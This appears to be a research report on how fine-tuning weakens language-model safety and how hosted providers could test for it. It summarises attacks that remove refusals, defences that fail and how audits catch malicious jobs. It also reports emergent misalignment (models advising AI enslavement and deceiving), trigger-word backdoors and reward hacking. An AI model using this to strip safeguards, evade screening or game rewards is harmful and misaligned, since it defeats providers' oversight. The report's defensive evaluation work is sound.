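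A low score did not always mean a safer model. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, but the two refused about equally often. The smaller model gave vaguer and less convincing answers. Scores also depend on the judge. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 under malicious attacks when GPT-4o mini scored the answers, and 0.76 when a small model trained for scoring did. If a provider set its limit at 0.8, the model would exceed it under the first judge but not the second.

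For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the team also reports an average of 0.35 after harmless training and a maximum of 0.88 over all attacks. The 0.35 is a worst case for a customer with harmless data and unlucky settings, not an estimate of typical harm, because the harmless runs went through the same search as the malicious ones, which ran 40 trials and kept the most harmful acceptable result. If the scores from different settings were spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.36, for example, a customer who picked settings at random would get about 0.2 on average, while the worst of 40 random trials would be about 0.35. The harmless training data was also an extract from BookCorpus, a collection of books, which does not resemble customer-service replies or contract summaries.

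Larger models did no better in a smaller set of experiments. With 30 trials of one attack, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

### Training for longer

Developers have tried to make models resist malicious fine-tuning by changing them before release. Five of the 21 models in TamperBench had such defences, and Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three further models. No defence withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. One defence, TAR, lowered the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but the defended model answered only about 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original.

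Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen such defences to see why they fail, and found that each relies on a narrow view of what an attacker might do. Some defences keep the model safe under small changes to its weights or internal activity, while others train it to withstand a short simulated attack. A third approach tries to make harmful training reduce the model's general ability so much that it becomes useless to the attacker. Once the weights are public, an attacker can keep training past whatever point the defender planned for.

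The team tested six defences on four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at three learning rates, for 72 defended runs in total. Each run made three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, and the team measured harm and ability at 21 points in each run. Every one of the 72 runs left the model more harmful than it had been at the start, and StrongREJECT scores rose by 0.372 on average. The defences made almost no difference to Llama-3.1-8B when the learning rate was at its highest. Its six protected versions ended up between 0.515 and 0.527, while the version without a defence reached 0.528.

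The 72 out of 72 result is a little less damning than it sounds, because the smallest rise was only 0.022 and the count includes models that lost much of their ability. For Qwen3-8B with a defence called VAA, the harm score peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241 at the highest learning rate, while accuracy on a 600-question test fell 44%, from 0.455 to 0.255. A rule like TamperBench's 10% cap would have rejected the final model. VAA also kept Zephyr-7B's harm score below 0.07 throughout, although the defended model started out much less capable than the undefended one. In other runs, the attack did not reduce accuracy. Llama-2 with the Vaccine defence had a harm score of 0.013 before the attack and 0.393 at the end, and its accuracy improved.

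A worst-case result therefore holds only for the amount of training the testers tried. The study's own exception, VAA on Zephyr, was tested for only three passes and might fail after ten. Each run also used a single random seed, and a different seed could change individual results. Zloczower and colleagues point to a check from earlier research on attacks against machine-learning systems, in which testers plot the attacker's success against effort and confirm that doubling the effort does not increase success. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the testers have not found the worst case.

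Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data may last longer, because the attacker has to teach the model something it never learned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning biological hazards as defences added after the main training did. However, AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) tested models that work with proteins instead of text and found that filtering worked, but its effects did not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

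### What carries over to hosted services

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), providers of closed models keep more control than those who release weights. For the results above, the most important control is over how much an attacker can train, because a provider can set a limit and run its worst-case test at that limit. The objection that an attacker could train for longer then doesn't apply, provided that customers cannot get around the limit by opening more accounts or by continuing from a model they have already tuned.

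Current limits are far too loose to have this effect. Zloczower and colleagues used 9,000 examples in their attack, and Google Cloud accepts up to 10 million for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Customers also choose the number of training passes. The whole attack would therefore be allowed unless screening blocked the data.

TamperBench gives some idea of what a tight limit on fine-tuning could achieve. Hossain and colleagues ran a weakened attack with at most 64 training updates, compared with up to 1,024 in the full version, and with harmful examples making up only 2% of the data. They then adjusted the settings of two defences to resist it. This lowered the harm score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B, so the benefit depends heavily on the model. After the full-strength attack, every score was 0.82 or higher with the same defences. A defence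 that is useless for open weights may therefore still help on a hosted service with a strict cap, but this would have to be shown on the service's own model.

Hossain and colleagues also left out defences that a host can apply during or after training, because nobody can force a person who holds the weights to use them. Ordinary hosted customers can't carry out the attack on internal representations, because they can send the model only text or other normal inputs.

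Searching for attack settings is also harder, because a 40-trial search means submitting 40 malicious jobs that the provider might catch. The auditing agent in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* caught 56.2% of malicious jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If each job were caught independently at that rate, an attacker would have about an 8% chance of getting three jobs in a row past the agent. But the narrow spread between attacks in TamperBench suggests that an attacker may not need to search much, and one who rehearses on an open-weight model could start with settings that already work.

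The gpt-oss result applies least directly to fine-tuning by customers of hosted services. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own reinforcement-training system and gave the model a browser and a terminal to practise with. Most hosted services offer customers much less, so the test probably overstates what their customers could add to the same model's abilities. But most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and allowing browsing, and neither requires a seven-figure budget.

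### Tests run through a hosted service

The best evidence about hosted services comes from people who attacked them as customers. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), by Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, argues that experiments on open-weight models and older closed ones reveal little about current commercial models. The team therefore used OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's own services to train the strongest models each company then offered for fine-tuning. Their method makes a model especially susceptible to particular prompts designed to get past its safeguards. It removed the safeguards entirely, and the resulting models gave specific, high-quality answers to nearly any harmful request.

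This was a worst-case test with screening on, and the companies' limits and checks in 2025 did not prevent refusal removal. The test does not show how dangerous the resulting models were, which depends on what the base models could already do, and it did not try to add new abilities. The companies may also have changed their checks since. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found a safety evaluation recorded in the log of an OpenAI fine-tuning job in June 2025, a step that experiments on downloaded weights do not include.

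No provider appears to have published a worst-case test of its own hosted service under the limits customers face. OpenAI came close with o4-mini, which it offered to customers for reinforcement training. According to METR, OpenAI first tried its malicious fine-tuning method on that model and showed reviewers the preliminary results. The published study includes only a small part of this work, the finding that o4-mini performed about as well as gpt-oss on biology once its refusals were removed. OpenAI used its internal training system, so the result shows what the model could do without refusals but not whether a customer could have produced the same model.

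Testing a closed model with its safeguards off shows part of what a worst-case fine-tuning test would, without any fine-tuning. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of several versions of OpenAI's latest flagship, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio found the model highly capable in biology, but not a distinct step up from earlier models. If OpenAI ever let customers train such a model, results from the version without safeguards would show what the model could do once its refusals were removed, but not what abilities training could add.

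## What do ordinary fine-tuning jobs do to a model's safety?

Customers can accidentally weaken a model's refusals when they fine-tune it. The damage ranges from almost none to nearly as much as a deliberate attack would cause, depending on the data, the training settings and the model. Most of the evidence comes from public datasets and open-weight models, so it shows what ordinary training can do, but not how often customers' jobs cause this damage.

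### Harmful, implicitly harmful and harmless data

The experiments that Stanford HAI summarised were run by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, who published them in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). The team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, where they could change only the number of passes over the data, and trained the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat themselves. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

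| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples, five passes | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 implicitly harmful examples, ten passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (harmless), one pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless), one pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (harmless, with images), one pass | Not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

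The implicitly harmful examples contained nothing toxic, but taught the model to put obedience first. No moderation tool the team tried flagged any of them. The tools did poorly even on the openly harmful examples. OpenAI's tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, although GPT-4 gave all 100 examples the highest harm score.

Alpaca and Dolly are general collections of instructions and answers. Alpaca has about 50,000 pairs generated by an OpenAI model, and Dolly has about 15,000 written by employees of the software company Databricks. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca for one pass produced about a third as many fully harmful answers as the deliberate attack did. Refusals weakened most for requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, so a test with few such requests would understate the damage.

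Qi and colleagues also mixed safety examples (harmful requests with refusals) into the Alpaca data. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 31.8% without them, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000, so doubling the safety data did not return the model to its rate before fine-tuning.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports results for two narrower tasks that look more like commercial work. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat to write database queries raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 1.5% to 14.9%, and training it to summarise conversations raised it to 25.5%. Each run made more than 600 updates to the model, but the rates had reached 13.6% and 22.1% after only ten, so a cap on the length of training would have prevented little of this damage unless it was extremely low. Early updates most affect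 the first few tokens of each answer, where a model usually begins to refuse or help.

Harmless fine-tuning seems to leave a model able to recognise harmful requests but more inclined to comply with them. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of Llama-3-8B before and after harmless training. The trained model still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it leaned much further towards complying with both. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* similarly concludes that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the model rather than erasing it. If so, a provider may be able to restore refusals fairly easily, but a test of whether the model can recognise a harmful request would not reveal the problem.

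Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed the weights during training. They first made a safer version and a harmful version of each model, which gave them a "safety direction" and a "danger direction" in which the weights could move. If θ₀ is the original set of weights, θ_t is the set after *t* updates and *v* is one of these directions, scaled to length 1, the movement along it is

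*p(t)* = ⟨θ_t − θ₀, *v*⟩.

The team trained three models on samples of Alpaca and Dolly. In all six cases, movement in the danger direction grew throughout training, while movement in the safety direction stayed close to zero.

Safety did not decline in proportion to this movement. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, the weights first moved about 6 units in the danger direction while the safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. In the 2024 results, by contrast, most of the damage came in the first ten updates. The low learning rate that Wang, Zhang and colleagues used in this experiment to get smooth curves may explain the difference. Either way, a provider should test the finished model, because an early checkpoint could score well even if later training makes the model unsafe.

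### Which examples do the most damage

A few examples can account for much of the harm from a dataset. Zhang and colleagues scored each example by how far its answer would push the model towards complying. They trained Llama-3-8B on different sets of 1,000 Dolly examples and tested it on the harmful requests in the DirectHarm4 benchmark. The original model gave harmful answers to 12.75% of them. The figure was 37% after training on randomly chosen examples, 91% after training on the highest-scoring ones, and 2% after training on the lowest-scoring ones.

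The high-scoring examples tended to have longer answers, and many were brainstorming tasks or open-ended questions. The low-scoring ones were mostly classification, information extraction, and questions about a supplied passage. This pattern held for all three models in the study. It suggests that fine-tuning a model to pull dates out of contracts carries less risk than fine-tuning one to be a chatty adviser, so a provider should record what each job is for.

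Removing the worst examples reduces the loss of safety but does not prevent it. Zhang and colleagues dropped the highest-scoring fifth of 10,000 Alpaca examples and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the rest. The model then gave harmful answers 32.5% of the time, compared with 61.75% without filtering and 11% before fine-tuning. Scoring the examples took half an hour on one graphics processor, which is practical for a provider, but the customer would lose a fifth of its data.

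Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead scored each example by how far it would move the model's weights in a danger direction, minus how far it would move them in a safety direction. They ranked each dataset by this score and trained separate models on five groups of 1,000 examples, from the riskiest to the safest. For Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, the rates of harmful answers were 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%. The rate fell from each group to the next in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and scoring version. Scores from the 8-billion-parameter model also put the groups in the right order for a 32-billion-parameter model, so a provider might be able to screen data for a large model with a much smaller one.

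Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, tested a more specific explanation. Suppose a model is inclined to refuse a harmless request, perhaps because the wording sounds dangerous, and the training data gives a helpful answer. The model may learn to answer that kind of request, or it may learn to refuse less in general. The team built datasets of such examples for three models, and an automated content check flagged none of them. A language model then rated each answer to a set of harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help):

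- training on a cleaned version of Alpaca gave average scores of 1.00 to 1.13;
- training on harmless examples that the model was inclined to refuse gave 2.08 to 2.82;
- training on openly harmful examples gave 4.59 to 4.74.

In another experiment, the team kept the answers the same and varied only how often the original model refused the requests. Refusal rates of 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% before training led to harm scores of 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 afterwards. But training on requests the model had mostly refused did not always make it comply with harmful prompts in general. In two other datasets, the model at first refused 91% and 94% of the requests. It failed to refuse 69% of harmful prompts after training on the first dataset, but only 5% after training on the second, where it could learn a narrow rule that fitted the training data.

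An honest customer could easily produce data like this. A hospital or a computer-security company might pay for fine-tuning because the base model refuses too many legitimate questions. But the effect depends on the proportion of such examples. In a set of 1,000, raising it from 10% to 100% increased the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse from 11% to 94%, and most of the increase came after the proportion passed 70%.

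### How much of the damage comes from poor settings?

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) argues that poor training settings cause much of the loss of safety that earlier studies had blamed on harmless data. After training on Dolly with standard settings, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 15.96% of harmful requests. A better combination of learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data reduced this to 4.62% and raised the model's score for general usefulness from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On Alpaca, better settings cut the failures from 18.46% to 8.08%, but usefulness dropped slightly.

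Lower learning rates and larger batches generally helped preserve safety. Kim and colleagues think this is because these settings keep the weights closer to where they started, and refusals survive only in a fairly small region around that point. To check this, they added random noise to the weights, and refusals disappeared while the model was still almost as useful as before.

Other studies mostly agree about the effects of learning rate and batch size. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches did more damage on Alpaca. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) found that batches of 10 or 20 did much more damage than batches of 50 when training on 100 maths problems chosen for their similarity to harmful data. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), harm rose with the learning rate and then levelled off. The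 effect of extra passes over the data is less clear. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* cites one earlier study that found slightly less harm after five passes than after one, and another in which harm tended to grow with more passes. It adds that researchers usually run each experiment only once, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the disagreement.

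Good settings reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Kim and colleagues cut the failure rate of Qwen2.5-3B from 63% to 13% and that of Phi-3 from 49% to 18%, which are large improvements but still poor results. On prompts designed to get past refusals, better settings reduced Llama-2's failures only from 57.5% to 48.9%. The team also chose the best results from a search, so customers with different data should expect a smaller benefit. TamperBench's scores for harmless data have the opposite bias, because its search kept the most harmful result. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives theoretical reasons to expect that better performance comes with some loss of safety, and that the size of the loss depends partly on how similar the safety data and the customer's data are.

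Hosted services often use LoRA, but a provider cannot assume that it will protect customers. LoRA helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where Llama-2 failed to refuse 3.72% of requests after training on Dolly. But Zhang and colleagues' models gave harmful answers to about 80% of requests after LoRA training on 10,000 Dolly examples.

These results make the choice of default settings a safety decision. Many customers will follow advice like Google Cloud's and leave the defaults alone, so one bad default could make a large share of the models on a service less safe. A provider could rerun a sample of jobs with several defaults and choose the one that reduces safety least without making the models worse at their tasks. It could also test Kim and colleagues' method, which keeps a running average of the weights during training so that the model stays closer to the original. With this method,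 Llama-2 failed to refuse 2.7% of requests after training on Dolly, without a search for good settings.

Better default settings would do little for the worst case, because an attacker can change them. On the implicitly harmful examples from 2023, Kim and colleagues got a failure rate of 46% with standard settings and 0% with the best ones. To protect against attackers as well, the provider would have to block the riskier settings, which might inconvenience some honest customers.

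### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Fine-tuning can also go wrong in ways other than making a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, arguing that AI should enslave humans, giving malicious advice and acting deceptively.

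In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They report that the trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a chosen set of harmless questions, while the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models hardly showed the effect. Results from small open-weight models may therefore understate this risk for the models that providers host.

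The apparent intention behind the answers seems to matter more than the code itself. Training on secure code did not have the same effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Later studies also produced broad misbehaviour by training models on other kinds of bad advice, including on medicine, finance and extreme sports. In some of these studies, up to 40% of answers were misaligned.

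Few customers would knowingly submit a dataset like these. A software company's old code will contain some security flaws, but also a lot of sound code, unlike a dataset made up entirely of 6,000 flawed answers. Most of the datasets in this research are also at least partly synthetic. Betley and colleagues describe one study that used incorrect answers written by people. It found broad misbehaviour, but the affected models also tended to become incoherent, which a customer would probably notice.

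Reinforcement jobs are a more plausible way for honest customers to make a model less safe by accident. If a customer writes a scoring rule with a loophole, training can reward the model for cheating. Researchers have found that models that learn to cheat this way can also start to misbehave more broadly. The customer may see only that the scores are going up.

An ordinary refusal test could miss this misbehaviour. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, whereas models trained to comply with such requests did not show the same broad misbehaviour. A provider therefore also needs to ask harmless questions and check the answers for malice or deception. The format of the questions matters too, because GPT-4o misbehaved more when it had to answer in a form that resembled its training data, such as Python code. Betley and colleagues also trained models that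 misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular word that a standard set of questions would almost certainly not include.

An average over all customers' models would hide a few badly affected ones, so here too a provider needs to know the share of models above a threshold. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) similarly argues that the training itself should limit how often safety gets worse, not just the average loss of safety.

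### What customers actually train

The published totals from OpenAI and Microsoft do not break down customers' jobs by purpose. OpenAI's 2024 announcement listed some common uses but did not give each one's share of jobs. It also described a customer-service model for the Korean company SK Telecom and a case-law model for Harvey, which makes software for lawyers. OpenAI staff helped build both, so they are weak evidence of what customers do on their own.

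If OpenAI's "hundreds of thousands" of models means at least 200,000, and its "thousands" of organisations means fewer than 10,000, each organisation trained more than 20 models on average. Many jobs are therefore probably new versions of an earlier one from the same customer. A simple random sample of jobs could include the same chatbot several times and miss customers who trained only once.

The mix of fine-tuning jobs has probably also changed since 2024. Base models can now do many tasks without extra training, reinforcement fine-tuning has become available, and OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new and inactive customers. A company that still fine-tunes a model in late 2026 may have more specialised needs than the typical customer of 2024.

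Researchers don't have real customer jobs to study, so they use Alpaca and Dolly. These datasets are free and make it easier to compare studies, but they don't represent customers' data well. They teach a model to follow instructions on many subjects, which the models on hosted services can already do, whereas a customer usually wants one task done in one way. Dolly also contains examples that most companies would not put in their training data, such as advice on faking a fever to get out of school.

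The choice of public dataset can also decide the result. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 15,000 examples from a third collection, ORCA, and it still refused every harmful request in their test. After training on a similar number of Dolly examples, it failed to refuse 16%. Even studies of the same dataset can seem to disagree. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.13 out of 5 for harm after Wang, Hu and colleagues trained it on 1,000 examples of cleaned Alpaca data. It gave harmful answers to 62% of requests after Zhang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 examples of the ordinary version. The two teams used different harmful requests, settings and measures, so both results may be right. Neither is a good estimate of how safe a model would be after a company fine-tuned it to answer emails politely.

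### How a provider could sample its own jobs

A provider can do much better with its own records, which already contain the size of each dataset, the settings, the training method and the base model. Each job's purpose is harder to get, but the provider could ask customers to choose from a short list when they create a job, or have a language model read a few examples and return only a label.

Jobs should be grouped by dataset size because its effect is hard to predict. For Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on Dolly, increasing the training set from 1,000 random examples to 10,000 raised the rate of harmful answers on DirectHarm4 from 21.5% to 80.5%. The same increase lowered the rate from 37% to 24% for Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on Alpaca. The groups should also separate jobs with default settings from those with changed settings, and first fine-tuning jobs from those that continue from an already fine-tuned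 model.

Within each group, the provider can pick customers at random and then pick one or more jobs from each. It makes sense to take extra jobs from small groups that seem risky, as long as the final figure corrects for this. If *w_s* is group *s*'s share of all jobs and *h_s* is the share of bad models in the sample from that group, the estimate for the whole service is

Σ *w_s h_s*, added up over all the groups.

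For simplicity, the following made-up example uses three groups and assumes that every customer ran one job.

| Group | Share of all jobs | Jobs sampled | Bad models found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and extraction | 60% | 100 | 0 |
| Customer service and advice | 35% | 100 | 2 |
| Role-play and creative writing | 5% | 100 | 10 |

The estimate is 0.35 × 2% + 0.05 × 10%, or 1.2%. Dividing the 12 bad models by the 300 in the sample would give 4%, because that treats role-play as a third of the service. If customers ran different numbers of jobs, the provider would also have to correct for each job's chance of selection.

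The provider can do most of this without anyone reading customers' data. Qi and colleagues warned that inspecting training data raises concerns about privacy and intellectual property, but a safety test needs only the finished model. Software can send it a standard set of requests, score the answers and then delete them, since a tuned model may repeat confidential text from its training data. The test should use the customer's own system prompt (the standing instructions that come before each conversation), because this can affect how often a model refuses. Researchers would see only the scores and the group labels, and the provider could merge groups so small that a result might identify a customer. The provider would still have to check that its contracts allow such tests.

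Testing a new base model or a new default is harder, because the provider has to rerun the training on customers' data. It could ask for permission and offer free training in return. But hospitals and banks may be more likely to refuse, and the sample would then miss some of the more sensitive uses. For those groups, the provider could write artificial datasets that match theirs in purpose, size and answer length. It could check these datasets by training the old base model on them and comparing the scores with those of real customers' models. A provider opening its first fine-tuning service has no records, so it would have to start with a limited preview and sample the first customers' jobs.

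## How many test jobs does each approach need?

A provider can calculate in advance how many jobs a typical-job test needs. For example, if 299 randomly chosen jobs produce no failures, the provider can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of jobs fail. A worst-case test has no equivalent number, because an attacker picks a job instead of drawing one at random. The provider can only search more or less thoroughly, and each search method depends on an assumption about where the most harmful jobs are.

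### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a provider draws *n* jobs at random, tests the finished models and finds none above its harm threshold. If a share *p* of all jobs is bad, the chance of drawing *n* good ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Once that chance falls below 5%, the provider can rule out that value of *p* with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

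For *p* = 1%, the formula gives 298.07, which rounds up to 299 jobs.

| Random jobs tested, all clean | Claim at 95% confidence | Bad models the claim still allows in 100,000 jobs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Under 5% fail | Up to 5,000 |
| 299 | Under 1% fail | Up to 1,000 |
| 2,995 | Under 0.1% fail | Up to 100 |

Surgeons have the same problem when they report on an operation that has had no complications so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend taking about 3/*n* as the upper limit on an event's rate after *n* cases without it, where *n* is above 30. A surgeon with 100 clean operations can rule out only complication rates above about 3%.

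If the provider finds one bad model among its 299 jobs, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%. To support the 1% claim with one failure, it would have needed 473 jobs. It should also fix the sample size before it starts, because a provider that keeps sampling until the result looks good can get there by luck.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) points out that the formula assumes independent trials. Fine-tuning jobs from the same customer are often near copies. If a sample has *m* jobs from each customer and the results within a customer have correlation *ρ*, a standard approximation divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For example, with ten jobs from each of 30 customers and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5. The 300 jobs are then equivalent to about 55 independent jobs and support a claim of roughly 5%, instead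 of the 1% that 300 independent jobs would support. This is a good reason to sample customers first and then jobs within each customer.

The safety test may also miss some bad models. If it catches 80% of them, 299 clean results support a limit of 1.25% (1% divided by 0.8).

A provider that already has relevant evidence may need fewer new jobs. In a Bayesian analysis, the provider starts with a probability distribution for *p*, called a prior, and updates it with the new results. A prior worth 99 earlier clean jobs cuts the number of new jobs needed for the 1% claim from 299 to 200. But if those earlier jobs used a different base model, they may be weak evidence about the new one, and the provider would be counting tests it had not really done.

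Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare jobs. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 jobs a year (0.1%) are malicious. A random sample of 300 jobs has a 74% chance of containing none of them (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). The provider would need to sample 2,995 jobs for a 95% chance of including at least one, and it might learn little from that one about the methods used in the other 99.

### Why no such bound covers an attacker

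The calculation works because each kind of job turns up in the sample about as often as it does on the service. That doesn't hold for an attacker, who can deliberately choose a rare job. If one possible job in a million produces a dangerous model and the attacker knows which one, the attacker's chance of producing that model is close to 100%, whatever the sample showed. Testing more jobs doesn't help, because even testing all 100,000 of last year's jobs wouldn't show what a dataset written next week will do.

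The provider could instead draw its sample from attacks, such as malicious jobs that its checks have blocked. If it ran 299 of these to the end and none produced a dangerous model, it could claim that under 1% of such attacks succeed. But the claim would cover only attackers who behave like the ones it caught. Attackers who got past the checks are missing from the sample, and new attackers can avoid methods that failed before.

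*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how an average can hide successful attacks. The developers of the TAR defence ran 28 attacks and reported the average result. Twenty of the 28 used the same dataset with different settings. The two that used LoRA defeated the defence, so an attacker would choose LoRA, but these two attacks made up only a fourteenth of the average.

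### Covering the training settings

A provider can test training settings more systematically, because there are only a few. Four settings with five values each make 5⁴ = 625 combinations. Running every combination with five random seeds takes 3,125 runs, and doing that for twenty datasets takes 62,500. Most providers will want a method that needs fewer runs. The table compares four ways to search the settings for one dataset, with one seed per run.

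| Method | Runs | What the runs cover | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 625 | Every combination of the chosen values | Nothing much worse lies between or beyond those values |
| Random search | 59 | A 95% chance of at least one combination from the most harmful 5% | The most harmful 5% includes something close to the maximum |
| Guided search | The tester decides; TamperBench used 40 | Combinations that look promising after earlier results | Similar settings give similar scores |
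| Covering array | 25 | Every pair of values for every two settings | The harm depends on at most two settings at once |

**Full grid.** A grid can make a defence look solid if it stops just short of the settings where the defence fails. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on the open-weight model Llama-2-7B after it was protected with a defence called RepNoise. The share of harmful answers stayed between 9% and 14% over a tenfold range of learning rates, but doubling the highest of those rates raised it from 9.63% to 54.51%.

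A hosted provider has an advantage here because it sets the limits on each setting customers can change. It can put grid points exactly at those limits, knowing that customers can't exceed them. It still needs points in the middle, because extreme settings can damage a model's abilities, and the most harmful competent model may come from milder settings.

**Random search.** The figure of 59 runs comes from the zero-failure formula. Each random run has a 5% chance of landing in the most harmful 5% of combinations, so the chance that all 59 miss is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A run in that top 5% may still be far from the maximum. Suppose the top 5% starts at a harm score of 0.30, and one combination in 10,000 reaches 0.90. Fifty-nine random runs have about a 0.6% chance of finding such a combination, and a 95% chance would require about 30,000 runs. The meaning of "the top 5%" also depends on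 how the tester draws the values. For example, a learning rate drawn evenly between two limits will be close to the lower one much less often than one drawn on a logarithmic scale.

Random search does have one clear advantage over a grid, because it tries more values of each setting in the same number of runs. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) illustrates this with nine runs and two settings. A three-by-three grid tries only three values of each setting, while nine random runs try nine. If only one setting matters, two-thirds of the grid's runs repeat a value already tried. In the 625-run grid, each learning rate appears 125 times.

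Bergstra and Bengio trained neural networks to classify images and found that usually only a few settings mattered, but that these differed between datasets. A tester therefore can't identify the important settings on one dataset and assume they will be the same on another. In a search over 32 settings, random search did as well as a careful mix of expert judgement and grids on four of seven datasets, and better on one. Bergstra and Bengio were looking for the best-performing model rather than the most harmful one, but random search covers the possible settings in the same way for either goal. Its advantage over a grid is smaller with only three or four settings, as on most hosted services.

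**Guided search.** Here software uses the results so far to choose the next run. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* introduced two methods that rank candidates by expected improvement, the average amount by which a run would beat the best score so far, counting a worse result as zero:

EI = E[max(0, *H* − *H*_best)].

Suppose the best score so far is 0.50. One candidate is sure to score 0.51, so its expected improvement is 0.01. Another has a 20% chance of scoring 0.80 and will otherwise score 0.30. Its expected improvement is 0.2 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.06, so the software tries it first, even though its average score is 0.40.

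Guided search can find harmful settings in far fewer runs than random search when scores change smoothly. Earlier scores don't predict a sudden jump like the one in the RepNoise results, so guided search may keep refining a region that is only mildly harmful. It is also slower because later runs depend on earlier ones, whereas random runs can all run at the same time.

**Covering arrays**, a method from software testing, include every combination of values for each pair of settings. Four settings with five values each form six pairs with 25 combinations each, or 150 in total. Each run covers six of these, one per pair, so 25 well-chosen runs can cover all 150. If the tester chose 25 runs at random, any particular combination would have only about a 64% chance of appearing.

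The saving is larger when the tester includes the datasets. With twenty datasets, there are 12,500 combinations of dataset and settings, but 100 runs can cover every pair of values, including each dataset with each value of each setting. However, testing every pair may miss a harm that occurs only when three particular values are combined. The 25-run array covers only a fifth of the possible triples of setting values, and covering all of them takes 125 runs.

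Two changes to the learning-rate schedule were especially effective together in the attacks on TAR. A tester using a covering array that included both settings would have tried that combination, but one who changed a single setting at a time would not.

None of these methods solves the problem of choosing the datasets. Datasets have no natural order, as learning rates do, so a tester can't reason about what lies between a set of recipes and a set of insecure programs. Testing on twenty datasets therefore covers only the twenty kinds of data that the testers thought of.

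### How much does the random seed matter?

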